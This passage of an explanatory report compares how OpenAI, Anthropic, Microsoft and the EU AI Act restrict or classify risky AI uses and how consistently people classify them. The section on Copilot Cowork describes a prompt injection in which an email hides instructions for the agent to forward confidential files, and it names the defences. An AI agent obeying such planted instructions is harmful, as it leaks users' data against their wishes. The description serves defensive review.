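| What OpenAI relaxes | Some models refuse less, but not GPT-6.2 Astra, its newest flagship | GPT-6.2 Astra also refuses less, and customers can use a specialised cyber model |

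According to OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding*, the identity-checking company Persona verifies a business, and OpenAI then decides whether it is suitable. OpenAI may ask what the organisation does, how skilled it is in security, and what defensive work it has planned. Individuals must verify their identity, and OpenAI also checks whether they have set up hardware security keys, small devices that make an account harder to steal. Paying for a subscription doesn't guarantee approval.

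Approval changes how the model answers the same request. In the guide, OpenAI suggests that a newly approved customer ask for a harmless demonstration of an attack on a known flaw in web software. With the right access, the model may build a demonstration that runs only on the customer's own computer. Without that access, it may refuse and offer a tool that checks whether a system has the flaw.

OpenAI still limits what verified customers can do. They can test only systems they own or have explicit permission to test, and they can't pass their access on to their own customers. Administrators must switch on this access for particular users or projects, which gives a dishonest employee fewer opportunities to misuse it. OpenAI's strongest cyber model, GPT-6 Cyber, needs separate approval, and by default it accepts requests from other software only if they come from internet addresses on an approved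 list.

Verified access makes the declared use part of the decision again, because applicants have to explain what they plan to do. Their explanation is better evidence than one from an ordinary account, since OpenAI knows who gave it and can compare it with the organisation's normal work. A bank with a security department, for example, has a believable reason to look for flaws in its own software. But the checks favour established organisations. A volunteer who maintains a program that millions of people use can apply for Blue but not Red, and so can't normally get the newest flagship model with reduced refusals, even if the program badly needs checking.

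Biology has a similar problem, because research that helps develop a vaccine may also help someone make a disease more dangerous. In April 2026 OpenAI introduced GPT-Rosalind, a model for life sciences research, and offered it first to selected business customers. Axios' *OpenAI launches new AI model for life sciences research* (2026) reported that these customers had to be doing legitimate research, working to improve human health, and maintaining strong security. In September OpenAI opened the programme to eligible organisations worldwide, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026). Laboratories at US universities can apply through a separate plan.

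Vetted organisations that don't need the specialised model can apply to use OpenAI's ordinary models for biology. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* acknowledges that the standard safeguards can considerably hinder beneficial research. It says the company checks an institution's biosafety and security controls before granting access. These checks matter because an honest scientist could still work in a laboratory that stores dangerous material carelessly.

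### The restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic went further and decided against a general release of a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, because of its hacking ability, which the company said was a large advance on earlier models. Under a programme called Project Glasswing, it gave selected organisations access so that they could secure their own software. Anthropic therefore restricted the model based on its capability and then chose which customers could use it.

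The aim was to give defenders a head start. If a software company can find and repair flaws in its products before criminals have a model this capable, the ability to find flaws does more good than harm. But the developer chooses which organisations get this advantage first, and everyone else has to rely on those organisations to repair shared software.

Outsiders could also suspect Anthropic of exaggerating a model's abilities, since calling a model too dangerous to sell is good publicity. Even if the abilities are real, the case for restricting the model depends partly on whether it has improved more at finding flaws or at exploiting them. If it is mainly better at exploiting flaws, keeping it from the public makes sense, because that step of an attack does the damage. Defenders gain more from a model that is better at finding flaws, since they have to find a flaw before they can repair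 it.

The restriction provided a limited head start. On 9 June, about two months later, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the general public, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model. OpenAI released Astra less than three months after that. That much time could be enough to repair a browser, because its maker can send an update to most users within days, but hospitals and factories often run old equipment that takes years to replace.

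### The EU's systemic-risk category

The EU AI Act also has rules for highly capable models, separate from its list of high-risk uses. A general-purpose model has "systemic risk" if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Legislators needed a test that companies could apply without arguing about what "advanced" means, so the Act presumes that a model qualifies if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic computer calculations).

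Developers can estimate this in advance. A common approximation for language models is

training operations ≈ 6 × number of parameters × number of tokens,

where parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model and tokens are the pieces of text it learns from. A model with 200 billion parameters, trained on 10 trillion tokens, would take about 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations and cross the line. A model with half as many parameters and the same data would take about 6 × 10²⁴ and stay below it.

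The provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of its model meeting the threshold, or of learning that it will. The provider can argue that the model doesn't present systemic risk despite the computing used. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, based on factors such as its abilities and number of users. Providers of these models must test them, including with simulated attacks, and reduce the systemic risks they find. They must also report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. Providers don't need the Commission's permission to release these models.

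The amount of computing used to train a model is easy to count and hard to dispute, but it measures the effort that went into the model, not what it can do. As training methods improve, developers can get the same ability with less computing, so a dangerous model could fall below the threshold. The count also doesn't distinguish skill at hacking from skill at poetry. OpenAI's own thresholds avoid this problem by relying on tests, but OpenAI designs many of the tests and interprets the results.

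The law can also lead a company to reconsider risks it has left out. The EU's code of practice for these models includes harmful manipulation among the risks that providers should assess, along with weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. OpenAI had removed persuasion from its Preparedness Framework, but it covers manipulation in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to meet European and Californian law.

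### Harms below the threshold

The main objection to capability thresholds is that they miss most of the unfair treatment that AI already causes. Even a weak model can rank job applicants unfairly. Suppose a popular recruitment tool wrongly cost 200,000 people $10,000 each in lost wages. The total would be $2 billion, a hundredth of the $200 billion or more that OpenAI would count as severe. The harm probably wouldn't be "net new" either, because employers discriminated long before 2021.

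Checking customers wouldn't help much. The supermarket that buys the tool is a real business with a lawful purpose, so it would easily pass an identity check. Its applicants need protection from a mistake that the supermarket, though honest, doesn't notice.

Defenders of thresholds reply that thresholds were never meant for this purpose. OpenAI says it set its thresholds high so that the worst risks get enough attention, and that its other safeguards deal with lesser harms. Its usage policy, for example, requires human review of high-stakes actions in employment. Microsoft runs its sensitive-use reviews alongside its framework for dangerous capabilities, and the EU has rules for both the high-risk uses listed in Annex III and models that pose systemic risk. A recruitment tool built on a very advanced model could come under both sets of EU rules, with the software firm responsible for meeting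 the high-risk rules and the model's developer for meeting the systemic-risk rules.

This reply is convincing for hiring, which the lists of uses cover well, but less so for the companionship app that encourages emotional dependence. The app is largely outside Anthropic's high-risk list and may be outside the EU's, and OpenAI's capability thresholds don't cover persuasion. OpenAI says it studies how its models affect people's emotional well-being, but no score in that research would require it to delay a release the way Astra's hacking ability did.

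## The same six systems under company rules and under the EU AI Act

A firm may have to classify one AI product under several schemes, and the results don't always match. The table sorts six systems under Microsoft's sensitive-use triggers, Anthropic's usage policy and the EU AI Act. It assumes all three apply because Microsoft's staff help build or deploy each system, it runs on Claude, and its provider sells it in the EU.

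| System | Microsoft | Anthropic | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool that ranks job applicants | Sensitive: life opportunities | High-risk: employment | High-risk: employment |
| Screening tool for private tenants | Sensitive: life opportunities | High-risk: housing | High-risk only if it evaluates creditworthiness |
| Consumer chatbot that interprets medical test results | Sensitive: injury | High-risk: medical | High-risk if it is a medical device that needs outside assessment |
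| Office agent that sends emails | Sensitive, because it acts on its own | Ordinary use | Not high-risk, but some duties to disclose AI |
| Software that approves welfare claims | Sensitive: life opportunities | High-risk, but approvals need no human reviewer | High-risk, including approvals |
| Tool that helps police decide whom to investigate | Sensitive: legal status and human rights | Forbidden | High-risk, or banned if it relies solely on profiling |

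Some entries are less certain than others. Microsoft has described its reviews of a health chatbot and an office agent, but the other entries in its column apply its published criteria to systems it may never have seen. The EU column relies on the European Commission's draft guidelines, which a court could reject.

### Ranking job applicants

All three schemes single out the hiring tool. The Commission's draft describes a very similar tool, which compares CVs with a job description and gives recruiters a list, such as the top five candidates. The draft warns that such a tool could give low ranks to candidates of one gender or to people with disabilities.

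The schemes agree less about tools that affect people's work in other ways. Suppose a website ranks self-employed plumbers for householders who need a repair. The European Commission would treat it as high-risk, since a plumber near the bottom of the list may get no work. Anthropic's employment category refers to candidates and workers, so it probably doesn't cover a householder choosing a plumber. Annex III also covers software that decides who sees a job advertisement, and therefore who can become a candidate. Anthropic's list starts later, with the screening of candidates.

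Microsoft's criteria are broad enough to cover both, and might also cover a tool that recommends vacancies to jobseekers. The Commission excludes that tool because the jobseeker controls it and the employer never sees the results. But a tool that steered women towards lower-paid jobs could do as much harm as a biased recruiter.

### Screening private tenants

Both company schemes cover housing, but Annex III doesn't list private renting, so the tool's status in the EU depends on whether it evaluates creditworthiness.

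The draft defines this broadly, as a person's ability and willingness to pay for a service or repay credit. Most landlords want to know whether a tenant will pay the rent, so many screening tools will probably be high-risk after all. This applies even if a credit agency calculates the score and the landlord only uses it. A tool that ranks applicants by their references or pets would be outside the category.

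A tool whose main purpose is to detect forged payslips would also fall outside the high-risk category, because Annex III makes an exception for detecting financial fraud. An applicant whose payslips the software wrongly flags as forged could lose the flat, just as one with a low credit score could.

Software that evaluates applications for social housing is high-risk whether or not it assesses credit, because social housing is a public benefit. Two people applying for similar flats on the same street could therefore have different protection, depending on who owns the building.

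The gap between Anthropic's list and the law is wider for insurance. Anthropic's list covers pricing and claims for every kind of insurance, while Annex III's insurance entry covers only risk assessment and pricing for life and health insurance. That entry leaves out car and home insurance, as well as software that decides claims, even on a health policy. If a private insurer used software to refuse payment for an operation, Anthropic would require a qualified person to review the refusal, but the software wouldn't be high-risk under that entry.

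The European Commission reasons that handling a claim differs from assessing risk or setting a price. That is a fair reading of the text, though a patient who can't afford the operation would see little difference. Elsewhere the Commission interprets the entry broadly, extending it to private long-term care insurance, some personal pensions, and life insurance that pays off a mortgage.

### Interpreting medical test results

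A chatbot that explains blood test results could miss a disease or frighten a healthy person. Microsoft put a related product, Copilot Health, through sensitive-use review. Copilot Health answers questions using people's health records and data from their wearable devices.

The product team worried about answers that didn't come from credible sources and about users who left out important facts. For example, someone asking about a painful calf might not mention a recent long-haul flight, which could point to a blood clot. The team designed the chatbot to ask follow-up questions, and more than 250 clinicians helped evaluate it. Microsoft then released it to selected adults in the United States in May 2026.

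Those clinicians evaluated the product before release. Anthropic's policy would instead require a qualified person to review each interpretation before the customer's chatbot delivered it. If the chatbot interpreted 10,000 results a day and a doctor needed three minutes for each, the reviews would take 500 hours a day, which would require about 63 doctors working eight-hour days. Few firms could offer that cheaply, and users would no longer get an immediate answer.

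A firm could avoid the requirement by limiting the chatbot to general explanations, which Anthropic exempts. The rule therefore does more to discourage firms from offering the riskiest version of the chatbot than to make that version safe.

In the EU, medical device law largely determines whether medical AI is high-risk. Guidance from the EU's Medical Device Coordination Group, MDCG (2025), applies the Act's usual test for regulated products, so medical AI is high-risk only if device law requires an outside body to assess it. According to RAPS's *EU Commission drafts guidelines on classifying high-risk systems under the AI Act*, that requirement covers roughly Class IIa and above (Class I is the lowest-risk class), plus most products for testing samples such as blood.

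Software that provides information for diagnosis is normally in Class IIa or higher, so a chatbot sold for that purpose would be high-risk. One that only explains medical vocabulary probably wouldn't be a medical device. The law firm Osborne Clarke notes in *Life Sciences and Healthcare* that proposed changes to the device rules could alter which software needs outside assessment. A chatbot could then gain or lose high-risk status without any change to the AI Act.

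Annex III can still apply to a health chatbot that isn't a medical device. The European Commission gives the example of a chatbot that judges how urgently people contacting a mental health crisis service need help.

### Sending emails from the office

In its sensitive-use review of Copilot Cowork, Microsoft was concerned about jailbreaks, inaccurate work, harmful content, and prompt injection. In a prompt injection attack, an incoming email could contain hidden instructions for the agent to forward confidential files.

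Cowork can access only what its user can, and it warns the user about suspected attacks. It must get explicit approval before sending or changing anything, unless the user gave permission in the original instructions. Under that exception, someone who tells the agent to answer everyone asking about an invoice may have approved 40 emails without reading any of them.

Anthropic does not classify a system as high-risk just because it is an agent. Whoever builds or deploys an agent is responsible for what it does, and a consumer-facing agent that communicates directly with outside users must tell them it is AI. The high-risk rules apply only if the agent's work falls into a listed area, such as employment decisions. They cover an agent that decides who gets which shifts, but not one that only sends out next week's rota.

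The AI Act has no separate category for agents either, but an email agent may have to disclose that it is AI when it deals directly with people. The Act's rules on disclosing AI interactions took effect on 2 August 2026 (Mills, 2026, *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*).

The gap is partly sensible, because an agent that books meeting rooms doesn't need the same paperwork as a hiring tool. Data protection law and other laws also apply if an agent leaks someone's information. But the Act's high-risk category depends on the agent's purpose, so Microsoft's review is better suited to prompt injection, which can make an agent do something that neither its provider nor its user intended.

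Cowork's refusal to evaluate individual employees may also have a legal benefit, because it helps show that the agent isn't intended for one of the high-risk uses in Annex III.

### Approving welfare claims

All three schemes recognise that welfare decisions can seriously affect people, but they treat approvals differently. Anthropic waives only the human review for favourable decisions, so the claimant should still learn that AI was involved. The European Commission treats approvals as high-risk because a mistaken one can lead the welfare office to demand the money back.

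Delays can also hurt claimants. Suppose the software approves 700 of 1,000 claims on the day they arrive and sends the other 300 to caseworkers, who take six weeks. The software hasn't refused anyone, and Anthropic's policy probably wouldn't require a person to review the approvals. But if most people with irregular earnings were among the 300, they would wait longer than most other claimants. The Commission's draft says that flagging applications for further investigation can itself affect access to benefits by delaying or suspending them.

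Anthropic's approach gets money to people faster, while the EU's gives someone a reason to check who has to wait. An office could do both by approving clear claims automatically and regularly comparing which groups have to wait. The EU AI Act requires human oversight of a high-risk system, but it doesn't generally require a person to approve each result.

The EU is also more cautious about some tools that help caseworkers. A chatbot that tells a caseworker the claimant's age is not high-risk, but one that answers a legal question about the claimant's eligibility is, because its answer may settle the case. The draft exempts software that summarises medical reports only if the caseworker also reviews the relevant information in the reports. Anthropic exempts internal summaries without that condition.

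A program that only does simple arithmetic, such as checking whether income is below a set limit, may fall outside both Anthropic's policy and the EU AI Act. Anthropic exempts programs that apply fixed rules, and the European Commission says some automated decision-making systems aren't AI under the Act.

### Choosing whom the police investigate

Anthropic forbids customers to use its models to make or suggest decisions about whom to investigate, even if a detective makes the final choice. Microsoft's three triggers include no comparable ban. Its reviewers would consider the particular tool and could refuse it or set conditions. They have rejected facial recognition for traffic stops but allowed a trial of it in a prison.

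The ban may have an exception, because Anthropic can agree on different restrictions with certain government customers if it judges the contract and safeguards adequate. It's unclear from the policy whether a police force could get such a contract, so the table shows the ordinary rule.

In the EU, the tool's legal status depends on how it chooses suspects. The Act bans software that relies solely on profiling or personality traits to predict whether someone will commit a crime. The software is high-risk if it supports an assessment that already rests on verifiable facts linked to a crime. The European Commission gives the example of software that looks for potential suspects in a missing child case by examining the movements and past offences of registered sex offenders who live nearby. It would be high-risk because it profiles people, but it wouldn't be banned, because it also uses verifiable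 facts.

Being high-risk doesn't make the software lawful. Police must also comply with other EU law and their own country's law, which may forbid it.

Tools that don't evaluate individuals can fall outside the EU AI Act's high-risk category. One example is a map that predicts where burglaries are likely, though police using it may send more officers to a neighbourhood they already watch closely. Anthropic permits some aggregated analysis but lists predictive policing as a banned use, so a customer can't safely assume the map is allowed.

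Anthropic similarly forbids emotion recognition everywhere except for medical or safety reasons, while the EU bans it only in workplaces and educational institutions and generally treats other uses as high-risk. A company can set a simpler and stricter rule than a legislature because a police force that disagrees with it can look for another supplier.

### Who checks the systems

The same label can lead to very different checks.

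| | Microsoft | Anthropic | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who checks | A central office, with the product team | A qualified person working with the customer | The provider, or an outside body for some products |
| When | Before release | Before someone receives the advice or acts on the decision | Before sale, with monitoring afterwards |
| What the public can see | Totals, selected cases and guidance on some products | The rules and totals for banned accounts | Database entries for most Annex III systems |
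| What happens after a breach or bad result | The team changes or abandons the project | Anthropic warns, restricts or cuts off the customer | Authorities order changes or impose fines |

The medical chatbot gets the most independent check under EU law, since an outside body must examine it before sale. The providers of the hiring and police tools can normally assess those tools themselves. The EU requires more outside scrutiny of the chatbot because medical device law already had a system of independent assessors, even though a wrongful arrest is at least as serious as a misread blood test.

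Microsoft's central office would review all six systems, but its reviewers work for the company that wants to sell the product. Reviewers under Anthropic's rules have a similar conflict, because the customer normally chooses and pays them.

### What the public sees

The EU's public database should eventually show whether a particular hiring tool is high-risk. The European Commission encourages buyers to check the entries for systems whose providers claim an exception. Only public authorities can see the entries for police tools. This protects investigations, but it hides the systems that are hardest for people to discover themselves.

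Between January and its 2026 report, Microsoft published 20 documents on the abilities and limits of its applications and platforms. They help customers use the products, but they don't list its decisions on sensitive uses. Anthropic publishes its rules in full but has no public list of customers with high-risk uses.

People affected by a decision may find a direct notice more useful than any database. Anthropic already requires its customers to give one. Starting in December 2027, the AI Act will require deployers to tell people when an Annex III system makes or helps make a decision about them.

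### What the penalties are worth

The AI Act's highest fines are for banned practices and can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, according to *EU AI Act High-Risk Deadline Extended to 2027* (Mills, 2026). Fines for breaching the high-risk duties can reach €15 million or 3%. A company that sells software for choosing suspects therefore has a strong reason to establish whether the software relies solely on profiling.

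Mills also reports the Commission's estimate that compliance adds €23,850 to €40,400 to the cost of certain high-risk systems. That is far less than the maximum fine of €15 million, but the maximum is lower for small companies. If the firm behind the hiring tool has a turnover of €5 million, its maximum fine is 3% of turnover, or €150,000. At the higher estimate, compliance costs about 27% of that fine. A firm that cared only about money, and expected either the maximum fine or none, would therefore save by ignoring the rules unless it thought its chance of being fined was above about 27%.

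The firm has other reasons to comply, since the authorities can order it to correct the tool and careful customers may refuse to buy it. Fines may have less effect on the police force or welfare office that uses a system, because each EU country decides to what extent public bodies can be fined.

Anthropic's sanctions can take effect much faster. Losing access to Claude could stop the firm's product working the same day, and moving to another model might take weeks. Microsoft can block a team's launch before the product has any customers. The EU can already punish banned practices, but the Act's high-risk duties don't yet apply to a firm that sells a badly tested hiring tool.

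## Do different people put the same use in the same category?

A list of high-risk uses or a set of general criteria only works if competent people apply it the same way. Suppose two software firms sell nearly identical recruitment tools, but only one classifies its tool as high-risk. That firm pays for testing and documentation that its competitor skips, and job applicants screened by the competitor's tool get less protection.

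### From 106 business systems to 628 startups

appliedAI, a German initiative that promotes the use of AI in industry, looked for unclear cases in March 2023, while legislators were still negotiating the EU AI Act. For *AI Act: Risk Classification of AI Systems from a Practical Perspective* (2023), it classified 106 systems from ten business functions, such as purchasing and human resources. It asked whether each system was AI, whether the Act covered it, whether the Act banned it, and whether it was high-risk.

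appliedAI rated 19 systems (18%) high-risk and 44 (42%) low-risk, and thought one might be banned. It couldn't place the other 42 (40%), so the true share of high-risk systems could have been anywhere from 18% to 58%. Nine of the ten systems in human resources were high-risk, and 13 of the 14 in marketing and sales were low-risk. In accounting and finance, seven out of ten were unclear. appliedAI expected companies to treat doubtful cases as high-risk, but its discussions with EU institutions suggested that most could be low-risk.

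These figures are now mainly of historical interest. appliedAI Institute for Europe warns in its *Risk Classification Database* that the results there don't take account of the exceptions in Article 6(3). Later guidance has also changed some answers. In 2023 appliedAI classed Danske Bank's system for spotting money laundering and fraud as a high-risk law enforcement tool. Under the European Commission's 2026 draft guidelines, such a system would probably fall outside that category if a bank used it to meet its own legal obligations.

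The institute's later study, *Risky Business or Safe Bets?*, applied the final law to 628 German AI startups. A language model with web search collected descriptions of 2,451 uses from the startups' public material. Five language models classified each use, following instructions that lawyers and AI specialists had written. Each use received the most common classification, or the lower category if there was a tie. Two experienced reviewers then checked the results and discussed any that either doubted.

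The reviewers couldn't classify 69 startups. Of the other 559, 142 (25.4%) had at least one high-risk use, 147 (26.3%) had transparency duties but no high-risk use, and 270 (48.3%) were low-risk.

appliedAI contrasts the 25.4% with the Commission's 2021 forecast that 5% to 15% of AI applications would be high-risk. But the forecast was about applications, while appliedAI counted each startup by its riskiest use, and the average startup had about four. If every use had an independent 7% chance of being high-risk, about 25% of startups with four uses would have at least one. The forecast could therefore still be right. The reviewers also ignored the Article 6(3) exceptions, which would have lowered the high-risk share.

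The models labelled 197 of the 559 startups high-risk, or 35%. The human reviewers moved 55 of those to a lower category and never moved a startup up to high-risk. But the reviewers saw the models' answers before giving their own, which may have influenced them, and appliedAI doesn't report how often the two reviewers disagreed with each other.

### Practitioners classifying their own systems

Most companies will leave at least the first attempt at classification to people who know the product better than the law. In *Self-Service or Not?*, Schnitzer, Hoeving and Zillner (2025), from the Technical University of Munich and Siemens, studied how such people cope. They turned the Act's rules into an online questionnaire, which two legal experts checked. Each answer determined the next question, and users could open definitions, examples and the text of the law.

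The researchers first watched 11 employees of a large international company use the tool to classify their own AI projects. Of those who later answered a question about confidence, only half felt able to classify a system with the tool alone. Another 67 employees then used an improved version without observers. Of these, 21 found particular questions difficult, and nine mentioned the one about whether other EU product laws required an outside assessment. To answer it, an engineer might need to know how the rules for lifts or radio equipment work.

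Some familiar terms caused confusion. The Act and the EU's machinery law define "safety component" differently, so an engineer who knew the machinery law could confidently give the wrong answer. Several people also misread the questions about banned practices, considering how someone might misuse their system when the questions were about its intended use. Microsoft asks its teams to consider both, so a person trained under one scheme could easily make mistakes under the other.

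Definitions and examples were the most popular forms of help. Only six of the 67 employees clicked for an expert's contact details, although the employees as a group rated having an expert available very highly. People who don't realise they have misunderstood a question have no reason to contact an expert.

Schnitzer and colleagues identified where people struggle, but they didn't measure how many answers were correct. Each person classified a different project, so the study can't show how often two people would agree.

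### How to measure agreement

The simplest measure of agreement is the percentage of cases in which two people give the same answer. It can be misleading, because two people who both call most systems harmless will often agree by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this chance agreement.

| | Ben: high-risk | Ben: not high-risk |
|---|---|---|
| Anna: high-risk | 12 | 8 |
| Anna: not high-risk | 8 | 72 |

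They agree on 84 systems. But each calls 20% of systems high-risk, so if they had handed out their labels at random, both would have said "high-risk" 4% of the time (0.2 × 0.2) and "not high-risk" 64% of the time (0.8 × 0.8). Chance alone would produce 68% agreement. Kappa is the share of the remaining distance that they covered:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

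kappa = (0.84 − 0.68) ÷ (1 − 0.68) = 0.5

A score of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. By a common convention, agreement is "substantial" at 0.61 or above, so Anna and Ben fall short. Their 84% overstates how well they agree about high-risk systems, because most of it comes from systems that neither of them called high-risk. Of the 28 systems that at least one of them called high-risk, they agreed on only 12.

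By the same calculation, agreement between appliedAI's models and reviewers is about 0.84. That is high, but seeing the models' answers first may have made the reviewers more likely to agree with them.

Kappa can also mislead when nearly every case gets the same answer. In *Tailoring EU AI Act Requirements from a System's Documentation*, Siqueira de Cerqueira, Kemell and colleagues (2026) asked five AI ethics experts whether a software tool had extracted the right facts about two systems. The experts said yes in 62 of 72 answers. Yet Krippendorff's alpha, a similar measure that can handle more than two raters, was −0.03. With so few "no" answers, chance alone would have produced slightly more agreement than the experts reached.

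### What experts agree on

The same five experts also gave their own view of each system's category. All five called the first system, a tool that ranks CVs, high-risk.

The experts disagreed about the second system, which outlines organs and other structures in medical scans and estimates facts about the patient's body. Three called it high-risk, one thought it was banned, and one couldn't tell. Only three of the ten possible pairs of experts agreed. The extraction tool had rated the system high-risk on the ground that it categorises people biometrically, but two experts commented that the documentation alone didn't support this.

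Two systems and five people are a small sample. The researchers chose the scanning tool because the fact that decided its category was open to dispute, so the result doesn't show how common such disagreements are. The experts weren't lawyers, and they had seen the software's classification before giving their own, which probably made them agree more. The study is still useful because all five judged the same systems. Neither appliedAI nor the Munich team had several people do this and reported the results.

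Schnitzer, Auer and colleagues (2026) measured agreement on a related task in *From Legal Text to AI-specific Risk Sources*. Four people with AI backgrounds sorted 87 of the Act's requirements by whether they concerned AI risks, processes or documents. The raters first practised on 21 requirements, and the team revised the instructions until average kappa passed 0.61. On the full set, kappa still ranged from 0.46 to 0.83 between pairs of raters, so shared instructions and practice evidently didn't make every pair agree closely.

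Legal training doesn't guarantee agreement either. For *AIReg-Bench* (2025), six law students, law graduates and lawyers read documents describing invented AI systems and scored how well they complied with the Act. Three of the six scored each document, and their agreement was only moderate. They differed most over risk management in a credit-scoring system, which two of them scored 5 and the third scored 1. Judging compliance is probably harder than choosing a category, since a credit-scoring tool can be obviously high-risk while the quality of its safeguards is debatable.

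### Uses that divide people

The studies found less doubt about hiring than about several other kinds of use.

| Kind of use | What people are unsure about | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Safety components | Whether the system protects anyone from danger | Software that predicts battery faults |
| Biometrics | Whether it identifies or categorises people | Software that tracks body movements on video |
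| Law enforcement | Whether a company is acting for the authorities | A bank's fraud detection |
| Managing staff | Whether it uses facts about individual employees | A shift planner |
| Generated content | Whether it writes new text or only finds existing text | An agent that monitors the news |

More information would settle some of these cases. appliedAI Institute for Europe explains that a shift planner might be low-risk if it considers only the expected number of customers, but could easily become high-risk if it considers employees' characteristics. The reviewers couldn't classify 69 startups, but they had only public descriptions to work from. Providers can look at their own software, so they would probably have less difficulty.

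Other disagreements would remain even if everyone knew how the system worked. A radiologist could explain every step of the scanning tool, and two lawyers might still disagree about whether estimating facts about a patient's body counts as categorising people. Resolving these disagreements requires a court ruling or an official example.

The Commission's draft guidelines include many examples, some of which address doubts that appliedAI raised in 2023. For instance, appliedAI was unsure what kind of contract a worker needed for the employment category to apply, and the draft now covers websites that rank self-employed plumbers. But appliedAI finished its startup study before the draft came out, and the Munich team collected its data even earlier, so neither study can show whether the examples help people agree on which category a use belongs in.

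The category can also depend on where the software is deployed. Software that predicts when machinery will need repairs may be low-risk in a factory but could be high-risk in a wind turbine that supplies the electricity grid. Two people can therefore put the same product in different categories and both be right, because they have different uses in mind.

### Language models as classifiers

A language model can apply the same instructions to thousands of systems, but its answers can still be wrong. Davvetas, Papademas and colleagues (2026), in *AI Act Evaluation Benchmark*, tested a fairly small model on 339 invented systems in four categories. They report F1 scores, which combine the share of a category's cases the model found with how often it was right when it chose that category. A perfect score is 1.

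| Category | Invented systems | F1 score |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | 70 | 0.87 |
| High-risk | 86 | 0.85 |
| Limited risk | 84 | 0.65 |
| Minimal risk | 99 | 0.45 |

The model correctly classified only 29% of the minimal-risk systems. Like appliedAI's models, it tended to put harmless systems in too high a risk category, which would create unnecessary work but leave fewer dangerous systems unexamined.

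The high scores for prohibited and high-risk systems are limited evidence that the model could classify real products. Another language model wrote the descriptions after being told which category each should fit, so the test measured whether one model could recover the instructions given to another. Descriptions of real products aren't written to fit a legal category. The researchers also defined limited risk partly by the Act's data-quality rules, which apply to high-risk systems, so some of the model's apparent mistakes may be errors in the labels.

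Stronger models answer most questions about the law correctly but have trouble with the same cases that people dispute. Virgolin, Haszprunar and Regenold (2026), in *Are LLM Assistants Regulatory Ready?*, put 110 questions about the Act to eight AI assistants. The best of them met every marking criterion on about 90% of the questions. The question the assistants failed most often was whether a system is high-risk if it only organises information, or removes duplicates, for a use listed in Annex III. The official answer was a clear "no", but the assistants tended to say "not necessarily" and failed in 45 of 48 judgements.

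The researchers concede that this may reflect the preference of the person who wrote the answer. "Not necessarily" is arguably the better answer, because a system that profiles people stays high-risk even if its task is narrow. A model's reported accuracy, such as 90%, also depends on who decided what the right answers were.

### Do factual questions sort more reliably?

Microsoft's routing software depends on employees answering factual questions consistently. They probably do when the fact is easy to check, such as whether a product processes voice recordings. But two engineers may disagree on whether a product contains a "safety component", even though that question also has a yes-or-no answer.

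*An Empirical Study and Assessment of EU AI Act Compliance Checkers* (Tao, Kahraman and colleagues, 2026) examined 12 online tools that help companies apply the Act, most of them questionnaires. Small differences in wording changed the result. One tool asked whether a system performed real-time biometric identification and treated any "yes" as a banned practice. Another asked about remote identification by law enforcement in public places, which is much closer to the actual ban. Someone with a lawful private system would have to give the first tool a false answer to avoid being told that the system was banned.

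If ten employees answered the first tool's questions honestly, all ten would get the same wrong classification, which would produce a high kappa. Factual questions move much of the judgement from the person answering to the person who writes the questions. That is an improvement if a skilled lawyer writes them carefully and revises them when someone finds an error, but otherwise one person's mistake will affect every project.

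Tao and colleagues also found that none of the tools checked whether a user's answers were complete and consistent. A firm could misunderstand a term without being warned, or change its answers until it got the category it wanted.

Chatbots were less predictable than questionnaires. One chatbot classified the same system as prohibited when running on GPT-4o and as high-risk when running on GPT-5. In another conversation, it changed its answer from prohibited to high-risk after the user objected. The second answer was correct, but an objection could just as easily lead it to change a correct answer to a wrong one.

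Most of the experts who disagreed about the scanning tool's category accepted every fact the software had extracted about it. Agreeing on the facts helps, but someone still has to decide how the rules apply to them.

### The missing evidence on company schemes

All of these studies concern the EU AI Act, so they can't show whether two Microsoft employees would report the same project, or whether two of Anthropic's customers would agree on when a summary becomes a recommendation. Microsoft's criteria may produce more disagreement than the EU's list, since "significant psychological injury" is more open to interpretation than "recruitment". But Microsoft's reviewers work in one office and can consult earlier decisions, which may make them more consistent than thousands of separate providers.

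On New Zealand's GovGPT form, only one team answered Microsoft's three questions, and it answered "No" to each. If a second team had filled in the form independently, officials could have checked whether the answers depended on who gave them.

A company could test this with only 60 hours of work. It could take 60 old projects, remove any sign of the earlier decision, and have three employees separately classify each one, spending 20 minutes on each classification. The sample would have to include projects that nobody had reported, because otherwise the company would learn only how consistently its staff judge the cases they noticed, and nothing about the cases they missed.

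## Can a developer know what its system will be used for?

People can agree on a system's category only if they know what customers will do with it. That is easy for the recruitment tool, which its maker sells for ranking applicants, but harder for a chatbot, which the same person might ask for a recipe and a colleague's appraisal. Capability thresholds avoid this problem, but a scheme that sorts systems by use needs some way to decide what a multi-purpose system is for.

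### Reading the purpose from the provider's materials

Under the EU AI Act, a system's intended purpose depends on what its provider says about it. Misuse falls outside the intended purpose by definition, even when the provider could have foreseen it. A company might therefore hope to keep a versatile chatbot out of the high-risk category by never mentioning high-risk uses such as hiring.

Under the European Commission's draft guidelines, an authority would in effect read all the provider's materials together, including its contracts, terms of service and usage policy. If they present the system as useful for a broad range of tasks, the authority would check whether they consistently limit it or exclude high-risk uses. If they don't, the system's intended purpose would include those uses, especially when the system can perform them and the provider could reasonably foresee them. A good chatbot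 can attempt most of the Annex III tasks that involve reading and writing, so a provider that says nothing about those tasks risks having them counted as part of the chatbot's intended purpose.

Forbidding a use in the terms of service may not be enough to exclude it. Suppose a firm's terms forbid customers to use its office assistant for recruitment, but a video on its website shows a manager using it to shortlist CVs. The Commission would give little weight to the exclusion, because the video promotes that use. The limits have to be clear, concrete and consistent across all the firm's materials. The firm would have a better case if it took down the video and made the assistant refuse to rank candidates.

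This approach gives companies a reason to be honest in their advertising, but it classifies systems more by what companies write about them than by how customers use them. Two identical chatbots could fall into different categories because one company marketed its product more carefully. A company could also face the full set of high-risk duties for a chatbot that people use mainly for recipes and translation, because it called the chatbot suitable for any task.

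### A usage policy as evidence

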